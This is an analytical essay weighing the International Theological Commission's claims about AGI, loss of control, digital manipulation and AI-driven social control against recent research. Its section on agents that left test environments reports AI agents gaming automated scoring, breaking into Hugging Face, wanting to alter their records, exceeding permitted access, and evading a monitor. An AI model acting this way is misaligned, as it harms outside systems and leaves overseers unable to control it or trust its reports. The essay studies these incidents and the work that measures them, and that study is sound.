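The Commission's statement that AGI is "still far off" (para. 41) is harder to assess, partly because it does not say what would count as far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. That term roughly means AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is similar to the Commission's AGI but not quite the same. A software company may consider 2047, 21 years away, far off, but it may perhaps seem less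 remote to the Commission, which was marking the sixtieth anniversary of a Church document.

The review also gives reasons not to rely on that date. AI optimists may be more likely to become AI researchers, and answers change substantially with the wording of the question. Experts know a lot about AI systems but have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can tell whose forecasts deserve more trust.

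Experts also disagree about much narrower questions. In a 2025 survey that the review describes, they estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of them put it at 81 per cent, while another quarter put it at only 30 per cent.

AGI may be "still far off", but forecasts are too divided for the Commission to state that as fact. Later in the same paragraph, it allows that AGI may be imminent, which is easier to defend.

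The Commission's other claim in paragraph 41, that there is "an intense race" towards AGI, has better support. Anthropic, a competitor in that race and the developer of the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that it is critical for safety and security to mature faster than AI's capabilities. It gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of development, which suggests it thinks at least some developers are moving too fast.

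In much of paragraph 41, the Commission objects to a form of knowledge that does without a body, a place in the world, and the education that each generation gives the next. It calls this "a threat to the true good of humanity". The objection does not depend on when AGI arrives or whether people can control it. Even an AGI that obeyed every instruction would trouble the Commission if people began to accept its kind of intelligence as a replacement for their own.

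### AI agents that left their test environments

Several events in 2026 test the claims about control more directly. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

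Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from the report.

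The investigators concluded that the trouble usually began when agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the group broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. Many also wanted to alter the records of what they had done. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the scoring program, not people.

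OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning, actions and tool use, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the model was taking part in a security exercise and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercise connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that fifteen real systems installed.

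Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by disregarding or misreading evidence that their surroundings were real, and by being willing to cause harm to complete a task. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns of the situation. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide what they had done, and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was judging its own products, but METR has agreed to investigate independently.

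### Whether AI sets its own objectives

These findings also help to assess an odd sentence in paragraph 36, "The development objectives are managed independently by the system." If the Commission means that AI systems choose their own ultimate goals, the incidents do not support this. People had set the tasks, and Anthropic's models kept trying to complete them. However, the agents did choose intermediate objectives, some of which went directly against their instructions. OpenAI's agents were told to solve each task in one specified way, but many instead worked for days on ways to deceive the scoring program. The Commission's sentence is therefore well supported if it is limited to intermediate objectives.

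The Italian text suggests another meaning for "development objectives". The English uses "development" both in that phrase and in "the development of effective solutions" in the sentence before, which makes both seem to be about software. The Italian uses *sviluppo* for "development objectives" but *elaborazione* for the earlier phrase. *Sviluppo* is the Commission's usual word for the development of technology and of humanity, the subject of the whole chapter.

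If that is what it means here, the worry is that societies will define progress as whatever their systems optimise. This would fit paragraph 27, where the Commission says nobody should entrust the goal of development to "anonymous laws or mechanisms". A bank that judged every branch by the profit its software predicted would be a small example. But its directors would have chosen the software and the measure, so "independently" would still be too strong.

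### Which claims the incidents support

The incidents best support the claim that companies sometimes cannot control their own systems (para. 36), but the cause was different from the ones the Commission mentions. OpenAI and Anthropic had access to their own systems and could read much of the agents' reasoning in plain language, but they failed to foresee how the agents would behave and to keep them inside the test. Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. Disclosing more to public authorities might be a good idea for other reasons, but it would not by itself have prevented either company's incidents.

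Wijk and colleagues' investigation also has a limited parallel with the vicious circle in paragraph 38. They had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have detected one. They thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

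Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the records of its incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning would have led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Other monitors would have caught it, including some that block dangerous actions as they happen.

None of this involved AGI or was irreversible, but it suggests that the Commission's condition is too narrow. The investigators were capable people who turned to AI because AI agents had produced more material than they could read, not because they had weakened or abandoned their own intelligence. This could happen long before AGI exists.

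The incidents provide little support for the claim that economic, political, social and military processes could become uncontrollable (para. 39). Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours, faster than people could easily follow, but the attack began in one company's tests and subsided within days. Evidence that whole economies or political systems are becoming ungovernable would have to come from markets, elections and wars.

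As for the fear in paragraph 52, some of what happened does resemble science fiction. The agents recruited one another and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". Yet the agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither investigation found signs of a plan to determine the future or dominate the planet. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

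## How does it say digital life makes people easier to manipulate?

In paragraph 39, the International Theological Commission warns about manipulation by those who analyse and shape other people's behaviour. In paragraphs 35, 42 to 46 and 68 to 71, it describes the people whose behaviour they might shape. According to the Commission, these people are anxious, unsure who they are, and have many contacts but few close ties. They argue in hostile groups, and they are losing the habits of asking for explanations and remembering the past. A manipulator could exploit each of these weaknesses, though the Commission mentions manipulation only in passing in these paragraphs and does not combine its observations into a theory of it.

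### Too much information and too few close ties

The Commission sees a benefit in digital communication, which reaches people everywhere at once and has made more of them aware of belonging to "one large human family" (para. 35). But people online can also feel like "insignificant dots" in a flow of information that nobody governs. The information changes constantly, so nothing seems settled. The Commission thinks this causes anxiety, insecurity and fear, and pushes people to build their identity on virtual contacts that belong to no particular time or place.

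Digital contacts are often "without bonds" (para. 42), and people make them in an endless market of news and personal data that they cannot always verify and that others often manipulate. The Commission quotes Benedict XVI's warning that seeing the media as merely technical helps to subordinate the media to economic interests and to attempts to impose cultural models for political purposes.

Suppose that Giulia, a student who has just moved to a new city, reads online that the local hospital is about to close. Two hours later she reads that the story is a hoax, and then that the denial is a cover-up. In her home town she could have asked a neighbour who worked at the hospital, but she doesn't know any of her 600 online contacts well enough to ring them. The confusion makes her want somebody to trust, and because she has no close ties, that person will probably be a stranger. This would make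 it easier for a stranger to sell her private health insurance.

The Commission offers no evidence of how common Giulia's situation is. Online contacts can also become real bonds, for example between people with the same rare disease who would never otherwise have met.

### Recognition and groups formed by "likes"

The Commission accepts that people need recognition, but sees the constant sharing of thoughts and emotions online as a symptom of uncertain identity (para. 43). Nature, shared customs and social roles used to give people part of their identity. People who have to invent one without this help depend more on others' approval, and try to win it "even by shouting or by distorting reality". The Commission believes social conflicts then become conflicts about identity, and citizens find it harder to recognise what they have in common. It connects this with the crisis of Western democracies,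 and says this leaves political leaders free to make important decisions based only on their own will.

Anyone who can give or withhold approval has some power over a person who badly needs it. Suppose Giulia posts a careful question about the hospital and gets three likes, then posts an angry accusation and gets 400. Her next post will probably be angrier, even though nobody told her to be angry.

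In this account, young people are already uncertain about who they are, and social media give that uncertainty an outlet. The Commission's only cited source for this uncertainty is Erik Erikson's book on youth and identity, first published in 1968. The book can support the idea that young people struggle to work out who they are, but it can't show that they struggle more than they did before the internet.

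In paragraph 45, the Commission says that social media allow experiments in direct democracy, in which every citizen can express an opinion, but can also cause strong polarisation between groups that treat each other as enemies "simply because they think differently". Society breaks up into "tribes" made uniform by "likes", and political debate becomes a contest between pressure groups instead of an exchange of arguments. Quoting Pope Francis, the Commission adds that such "closed circuits" help false news to spread and encourage prejudice and hate. For example, a false story about a hospital would last longer in a group with no nurses or doctors.

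The Commission credits digital media with more active citizenship and more direct political information (para. 42), and with new opportunities for dialogue and for reporting abuses (para. 44). It does not conclude that people should give these media up. The benefits and the dangers often have the same cause. A video of a police beating and a rumour about a hospital can both reach a million people within hours because no editor has to approve them. The Commission does not say whether the benefits or the dangers are greater.

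### Experiments on social media feeds

The hostility the Commission describes in paragraph 45 is close to what political scientists call affective polarisation. They often measure it by asking people to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they feel towards their own party and the opposing one. A larger gap between the two ratings means greater polarisation.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report an experiment with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. They paid participants to use either X's algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts for each user, or a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user already followed. After about seven weeks, neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off had significantly affected affective polarisation. In earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers replaced the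 algorithm with a chronological feed, limited the resharing of posts, or showed people less from like-minded sources. None of these changes reduced polarisation.

Turning on X's algorithm did change some political opinions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off. This may be why turning it off did not change opinions back.

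These results count against the Commission's claim about polarisation, but they support its statement that social media are not neutral (para. 42). X's feed moved people's opinions on public affairs in one direction, and many of them probably did not know which way it leaned. The experiment did not test whether anyone at the company intended this, so it is better evidence of influence than of deliberate manipulation.

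*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the Commission's view. The researchers used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which, for example, promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable and politically varied sources. Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in users' warmth towards the two parties fell by about 1.5 points out of 100. An earlier experiment on X, which Stray and colleagues compare with their own, reduced that gap by 2.1 points in ten days.

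If a different ranking makes people slightly less hostile, the usual ranking leaves them slightly more hostile than they need to be. The real difference could be larger, because the extension did not work on phones and could not change what other people posted. But Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for political violence or on empathy with the other side, and users reported slightly worse experiences. The gap between the parties has been growing by about 0.6 points a year for four decades. It started growing long before Facebook existed, so social media cannot have begun the trend, though they may have added to it.

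Some research also supports the Commission's suspicion of "likes". *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that both rewarded engagement and adapted to the user increased polarisation. This shows that the effect is possible, but results from artificial settings do not always hold on real platforms, where people see many other things and can leave.

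The idea of closed circuits full of false news has less support. According to Gauthier and colleagues, studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only what fits their existing views. Like-minded content was common on Facebook and Instagram, but studies of those platforms did not find that it changed people's attitudes. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which relatively few users came across misleading or untrustworthy information. The Commission's description therefore probably fits a minority of users much better than the average user. A minority can still do a lot of damage, but paragraph 45 seems to describe society as a whole.

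### Knowledge without explanations

In paragraph 46, the Commission says that people used to develop theories to interpret data and solve problems, but now look for correlations in the data and calculate rates of success. It fears that they will neglect critical knowledge as a result.

For example, a school's software might find that pupils who log in after midnight tend to fail their exams. The school can use this correlation to identify pupils who need help, but it does not explain why they fail. If the school bans late log-ins without asking why these pupils are awake, it may harm those who work in the evenings and have no other time to study. People who stop asking such questions are also easier to mislead, because they are less likely to ask who chose the data or who benefits from the answer.

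The Commission says the "greatest danger" is that people will limit knowledge to what AI can process. They might then dismiss questions about meaning, ethics and God as irrelevant or as matters of taste. In this way, "AI could effectively decide what is permissible to know". The Commission seems to mean a change in what counts as knowledge, not censorship. A student could still ask whether a war was just, but people would no longer think the question had a true answer.

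The Commission's account of how AI would exclude subjects such as ethics and theology is doubtful, because general-purpose language models readily discuss both. People would be more likely to exclude them, for example if a university closed its philosophy department because it could not measure the results. A more serious worry may be that if millions of students ask the same few systems about justice, the companies that train those systems will influence which answers seem reasonable.

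The Commission also mentions that delegating calculation, reasoning and translation to machines could reduce people's "mental agility and creativity", a smaller risk that is much easier to test.

### The experiment on essays and ChatGPT

The only experiment the Commission cites in these paragraphs comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The footnote refers to "various recent studies by MIT" but lists only this one.

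The researchers recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston and asked them to write short essays in 20 minutes, on questions such as whether people should always think before they speak. One group used ChatGPT, a second used Google without AI answers, and a third used no tools. Fifty-four students, 18 in each group, completed three sessions. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth, in which students from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups switched conditions. All the students wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG).

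Kosmyna and colleagues found the strongest connections between brain regions in students who used no tools and the weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after writing them. In the fourth session, when they wrote unaided, their connectivity rose but did not reach the level of the students who had worked without tools from the start. The researchers suggested that relying on AI might build up a "cognitive debt".

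Kosmyna cautioned in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity is not necessarily better, since it can be a sign of deep engagement but also of inefficient thinking or overload. The neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out that students in the fourth session were rewriting an essay on a familiar topic, which may use the brain differently. Connectivity increased when students switched to ChatGPT after writing without it, the opposite of what Green would have expected. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers call their study preliminary and warn that the findings may not apply to tasks other than essays. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to describe the study with words such as "dumb", "harm" or "brain rot".

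Others have criticised the study more severely. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. They say the researchers ran up to a thousand statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they corrected for chance findings. The study also contains conflicting statements about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session. Students who used Google could quote their essays about as well as those who used nothing, which does not fit the theory that delegating work to a tool harms people's thinking whenever they do it. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's basic assumptions about knowledge are at fault, in addition to its technical problems.

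*The cognitive impacts of large language model interactions on problem solving* reports partly contrary results from a smaller EEG experiment with 12 people. Participants who reasoned with GPT-4's help showed a lower mental workload but a stronger brain signal associated with attention, so people may sometimes put in less effort without being less engaged.

The closest thing to a larger replication is *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), though it used different tasks and did not measure brain activity. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57 per cent of those three and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had never had AI solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

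That comparison may have been unfair, because AI could have helped weaker participants to stay in the sample. A second experiment corrected this with an initial test, and the difference shrank to 71 per cent with AI against 77 per cent without. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the decline.

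Liu and colleagues support the Commission's remark about mental agility better than the study the Commission cites. They show that delegating work to AI during a session of about fifteen minutes can make people perform worse on their own immediately afterwards. They do not show that the effect lasts, although they cite an earlier trial in which secondary-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. In that trial, a version of the AI that worked more like a tutor reduced the harm. The results for hints also suggest that how people use AI matters at least as much as whether they use it.

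However, the Commission attached its footnote to a different sentence, the one about AI narrowing the horizon of human knowledge. Kosmyna and colleagues did not test whether students stopped asking about ethics or God, and some of their essay questions were about how people ought to behave. Their closest finding is that essays within each group had similar wording and topics, but this was true of all three groups, including the one that used no tools. The study weakly supports the claim about mental agility and gives practically no support to the claim about what is "permissible to know".

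### Forgetting and powerlessness

In the second chapter, the Commission says that digital culture tends to replace a living memory of history with a present "closed in on itself" (para. 68). Computers can store data from every period and retrieve it at any time, but they "do not remember". A memory in this sense belongs to someone and has a place in a story. For example, a woman who lived through a dictatorship can tell her grandson how it began and what her neighbours said. He can find the dates online in seconds, but they may mean little to him.

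The Commission calls the result "cultural amnesia" and says it leaves room for ideological reconstructions of the past, revisionism and denial, which people use to legitimise "power games or justify painful conflicts" (para. 70). This is the second chapter's most direct link to manipulation. For example, a government that wants to seize a border province may claim the province has always belonged to it, and citizens who know little history will find that harder to dispute.

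Digital technology is only part of the Commission's explanation. Paragraph 70 lists three causes of amnesia, none of which depends on it: prosperity, which makes people forget God and the poor, an excessive faith in science, and resignation to human weakness. Governments also falsified history long before the internet, often more easily, because they controlled the archives and printing presses. A citizen who doubts the claim about the province can now look up old maps and foreign newspapers. The Commission's best reply would be that such records help only people who already suspect something is wrong.

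The Commission says that forgetting also adds to the powerlessness people feel when society loses control of its own systems (para. 69). People then withdraw into "limited and protected horizons" and react quickly instead of thinking critically. Giulia might decide that nobody will tell her the truth about the hospital, stop following local politics and share whatever her group is sharing. But powerlessness can also make people harder to manipulate in some ways. A person who trusts nobody will not easily join a cause, though her staying at home may still suit those who already hold power.

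For this paragraph the Commission cites Christopher Lasch, an American historian whose book on the mentality of survival appeared in Italian in 1985. Lasch and Erikson both described people before the web existed. If they were right, many people were already insecure and felt powerless, and digital life may have deepened these weaknesses without creating them.

In paragraph 71, the Commission also blames the globalised economy, in which powerful interests promote "a single, mass-produced cultural model" at the expense of weaker cultures. This could be compatible with paragraph 45's account of society splitting into tribes, because rival groups can hold opposite opinions while using the same few platforms and competing for the same "likes". If so, a company that understood what holds one group's attention would know a good deal about how to hold the other's.

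## What evidence is there that AI increases manipulation and social control?

The International Theological Commission offers no evidence for its warnings about manipulation, social control and automated decisions (paras 39–40). Much of the best research on these subjects dates from 2025 and 2026. Researchers now know a good deal about how well AI can persuade people in experiments and how the Chinese state uses AI. They have much less evidence that AI has changed how people behave outside experiments, and the claim about social control can't be established without it.

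### Experiments on political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular position, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

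On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's position than the control group. People who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points. A conversation was also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

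The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Extra training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a second model picked the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial one. Size mattered less, and Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the largest they tested would gain only about 1.6 points. An extremist group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive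 system without the help of a leading AI company.

Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added surprisingly little, 0.43 points on average. This fits poorly with paragraph 39, where the Commission describes human action as something to analyse and then shape, because in these experiments the shaping worked almost as well without personal data.

An earlier and much smaller experiment seems to point the other way. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal information about the people they were debating. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.7 per cent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal information than when it was a human. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by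 21.3 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Nature Human Behaviour published a version of the study in 2025.

An 81.7 per cent increase in the odds is a smaller increase in probability. If a third of people would have moved towards a human opponent, about 48 per cent would move towards GPT-4. The estimate is also imprecise. With only 150 debates in each condition, the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal data directly and in far larger numbers, so their small figure is probably the better guide.

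It is debatable whether any of this is manipulation, in the sense of bypassing someone's judgement, because a model that offers facts and arguments appeals to judgement. But fact-checking rated only 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newest version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent with other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. Still, the falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that make many claims apparently get more of them wrong.

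Commercial models do not seem to refuse political persuasion tasks. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with 12,988 people, starting in August 2025. The models agreed to carry out the persuasive task in every conversation. A rating on a scale is not a measure of behaviour, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers who ran the British experiments, extends the finding from opinions to actions.

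### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics. In ordinary life, people mostly ask AI about other things, so a company that wanted to influence their political views would have to bring the subject up. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those remarks were blatant, but a company could be subtler.

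Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion. They built an AI assistant and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned the voters to three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the assistant covertly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

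Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated their question about a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were a referendum. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the covert method shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

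One reason is that the assistant rarely had an opening to discuss basic income, and mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations with the covert group. After five weeks, only a third of that group had come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. When the assistant raised the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More exposure did not seem to make the assistant more persuasive. The users whose habits gave it the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

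Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its assistant argue harder or more often would presumably lose more users, and outsiders could catch it by regularly asking the assistant the same questions and comparing the answers.

This is the best evidence against the Commission's warning about manipulation. The hidden method, which is closest to what the Commission fears, had very little effect. The open conversation worked but was easy to recognise, and participants rated it as far more likely to be an attempt to persuade them.

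A determined company might persuade people more effectively than Velez and colleagues did. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, and did not retrain the model to be persuasive or feed it biased sources. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But other parts of the design favored the covert method. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues and in prominent elections.

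None of these experiments measured votes in a real election. Velez and colleagues compare their small covert effect to the small effect of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate. They add that earlier research on using AI to target political messages at particular groups found similarly modest effects. Political scientists have known since the 1950s that persuasion works better in experiments than outside them.

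### From one conversation to an electorate

A rough calculation can apply these results to a hypothetical referendum with a million voters, split evenly between the two sides. In one scenario, a campaign builds an openly persuasive chatbot, and 5 per cent of voters talk to it a month before polling day. In the other, the maker of a popular assistant secretly instructs it to favour one side, and 40 per cent of voters use it. Both percentages are assumptions.

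In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the AI always argued against the user's existing view. Their figures of 21 points and 1 point therefore apply only to voters who initially disagree with the AI, half of those reached in this example. For the open chatbot, the calculation also assumes that 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month, as in the British experiments. The covert assistant keeps working until polling day, so its effect does not have to last.

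| | Open campaign chatbot | Covert popular assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached (assumed) | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Of these, voters on the other side | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Effect on their votes | 21 points | 1 point |
| Votes switched at first | 5,250 | 2,000 |
| Votes switched on polling day | 2,100 | 2,000 |
| Change in the winning side's share | 0.21 points | 0.20 points |

An effect of 21 points among the people who talk to a model thus becomes about a fifth of a point across the electorate. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so 2,100 of them change it by 4,200. That would reverse a result of 50.2 to 49.8 per cent, but not one of 51 to 49.

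The estimate depends heavily on how many people the AI reaches. If half of all voters talked to the campaign's chatbot, it would switch 21,000 votes, or 2.1 per cent of the total. But few people seem to seek out such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with its Claude models in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Only 0.51 per cent of them were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent users asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

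The covert estimate is especially uncertain. The true effect could be zero or as high as 3.7 points, which would mean 7,400 switched votes. In a real campaign, the other side could build its own chatbot, and the two might partly cancel out. A rival could not easily counter a popular assistant this way, because only its maker controls its instructions. The covert case therefore deserves more attention than its small effect suggests.

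### AI in Chinese censorship

Evidence on social control comes mostly from China. In *The party's AI*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied official procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, and tested how Chinese language models respond to politically sensitive pictures. They conclude that AI now carries out much of the country's online censorship, scanning huge amounts of material and deleting banned posts within seconds.

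Chinese law requires platforms to delete some content and, since 2022, to ensure that their recommendation algorithms "adhere to mainstream values", which in practice means promoting content that favours the Communist Party. A platform can also push an unwelcome post down the search results or show it to fewer people, and the person who wrote it may never find out. These practices are close to the Commission's description of human action as material for someone else's aims.

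Large companies sell censorship tools. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, sells smaller firms that have to comply with censorship rules a system that checks text, images, audio and video. Its tools can also give users risk scores based on their behaviour and check workplace group chats for prohibited content. Baidu, best known for its search engine, says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases, although its tools for this focus on fraud and cybercrime.

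People still do some of the censoring. Ryan and colleagues reviewed over 100 advertisements for censors' jobs and found that some employers asked for "political acumen" or an ability to spot emerging online trends. AI has trouble with satire, coded language and minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. The government is funding models in those languages, partly because companies have little commercial reason to build them.

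This is good evidence that Chinese authorities and companies use AI widely for control, but it has limits. Companies have an interest in exaggerating what their products can do. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the research. Above all, Ryan and colleagues describe what the systems do to posts but do not measure their effect on people. A citizen who never sees a critical article might have agreed with it if they had read it, but they might also have ignored it or heard the same criticism from a neighbour.

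### Facial recognition and protest

Economists have come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of unrest in Chinese prefectures with contracts in which local police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition technology. They first showed that more unrest than usual in a prefecture led its security agencies to buy more facial recognition in the next quarter, and more high-resolution cameras.

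It is hard to tell whether facial recognition works because police buy it where people are already protesting, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but is unrelated to what the police bought months earlier. They compared how much unrest followed weather that favours protest in prefectures with different amounts of facial recognition.

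The same weather led to less unrest where the police had more of the technology. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology (a measure of how much prefectures typically differ) cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no such difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. It therefore seems unlikely that protests declined simply because those places had more modern governments.

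The result for facial recognition alone is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it passes only a fairly loose test of statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues say their findings mean only that AI contributes to the state's power to coerce, not that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

More recent research also suggests that AI increases social control. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compares their locations with 136,330 protests in China. Cities whose authorities had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where there were many cameras. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests across a city. They reduced protests within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, though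 some of those protests may have moved a little further away.

The proposed explanation is that people behave more carefully in front of a camera, while facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. The city-level finding is only an association, since cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways. But the earlier study also found that facial recognition goes with less protest and that cameras without it have little effect.

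Sceptics point out that people in China still protest. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note that the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. In 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread across the country and turned into direct criticism of the national leadership, despite heavy surveillance and censorship. People also protest about unpaid wages, demolished homes and polluted water, problems that algorithms do not fix. The Communist Party also relies on neighbourhood committees and local officials, as it did long before it had AI.

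Both sides can be right, since protests may be rising because more people have grievances, and they might have risen faster without facial recognition. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent. Their argument counts against AI giving a government complete control, but the Commission claims only that control is increasing. The study of weather and unrest supports that claim, at least for Chinese cities in the 2010s.

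### Control outside China

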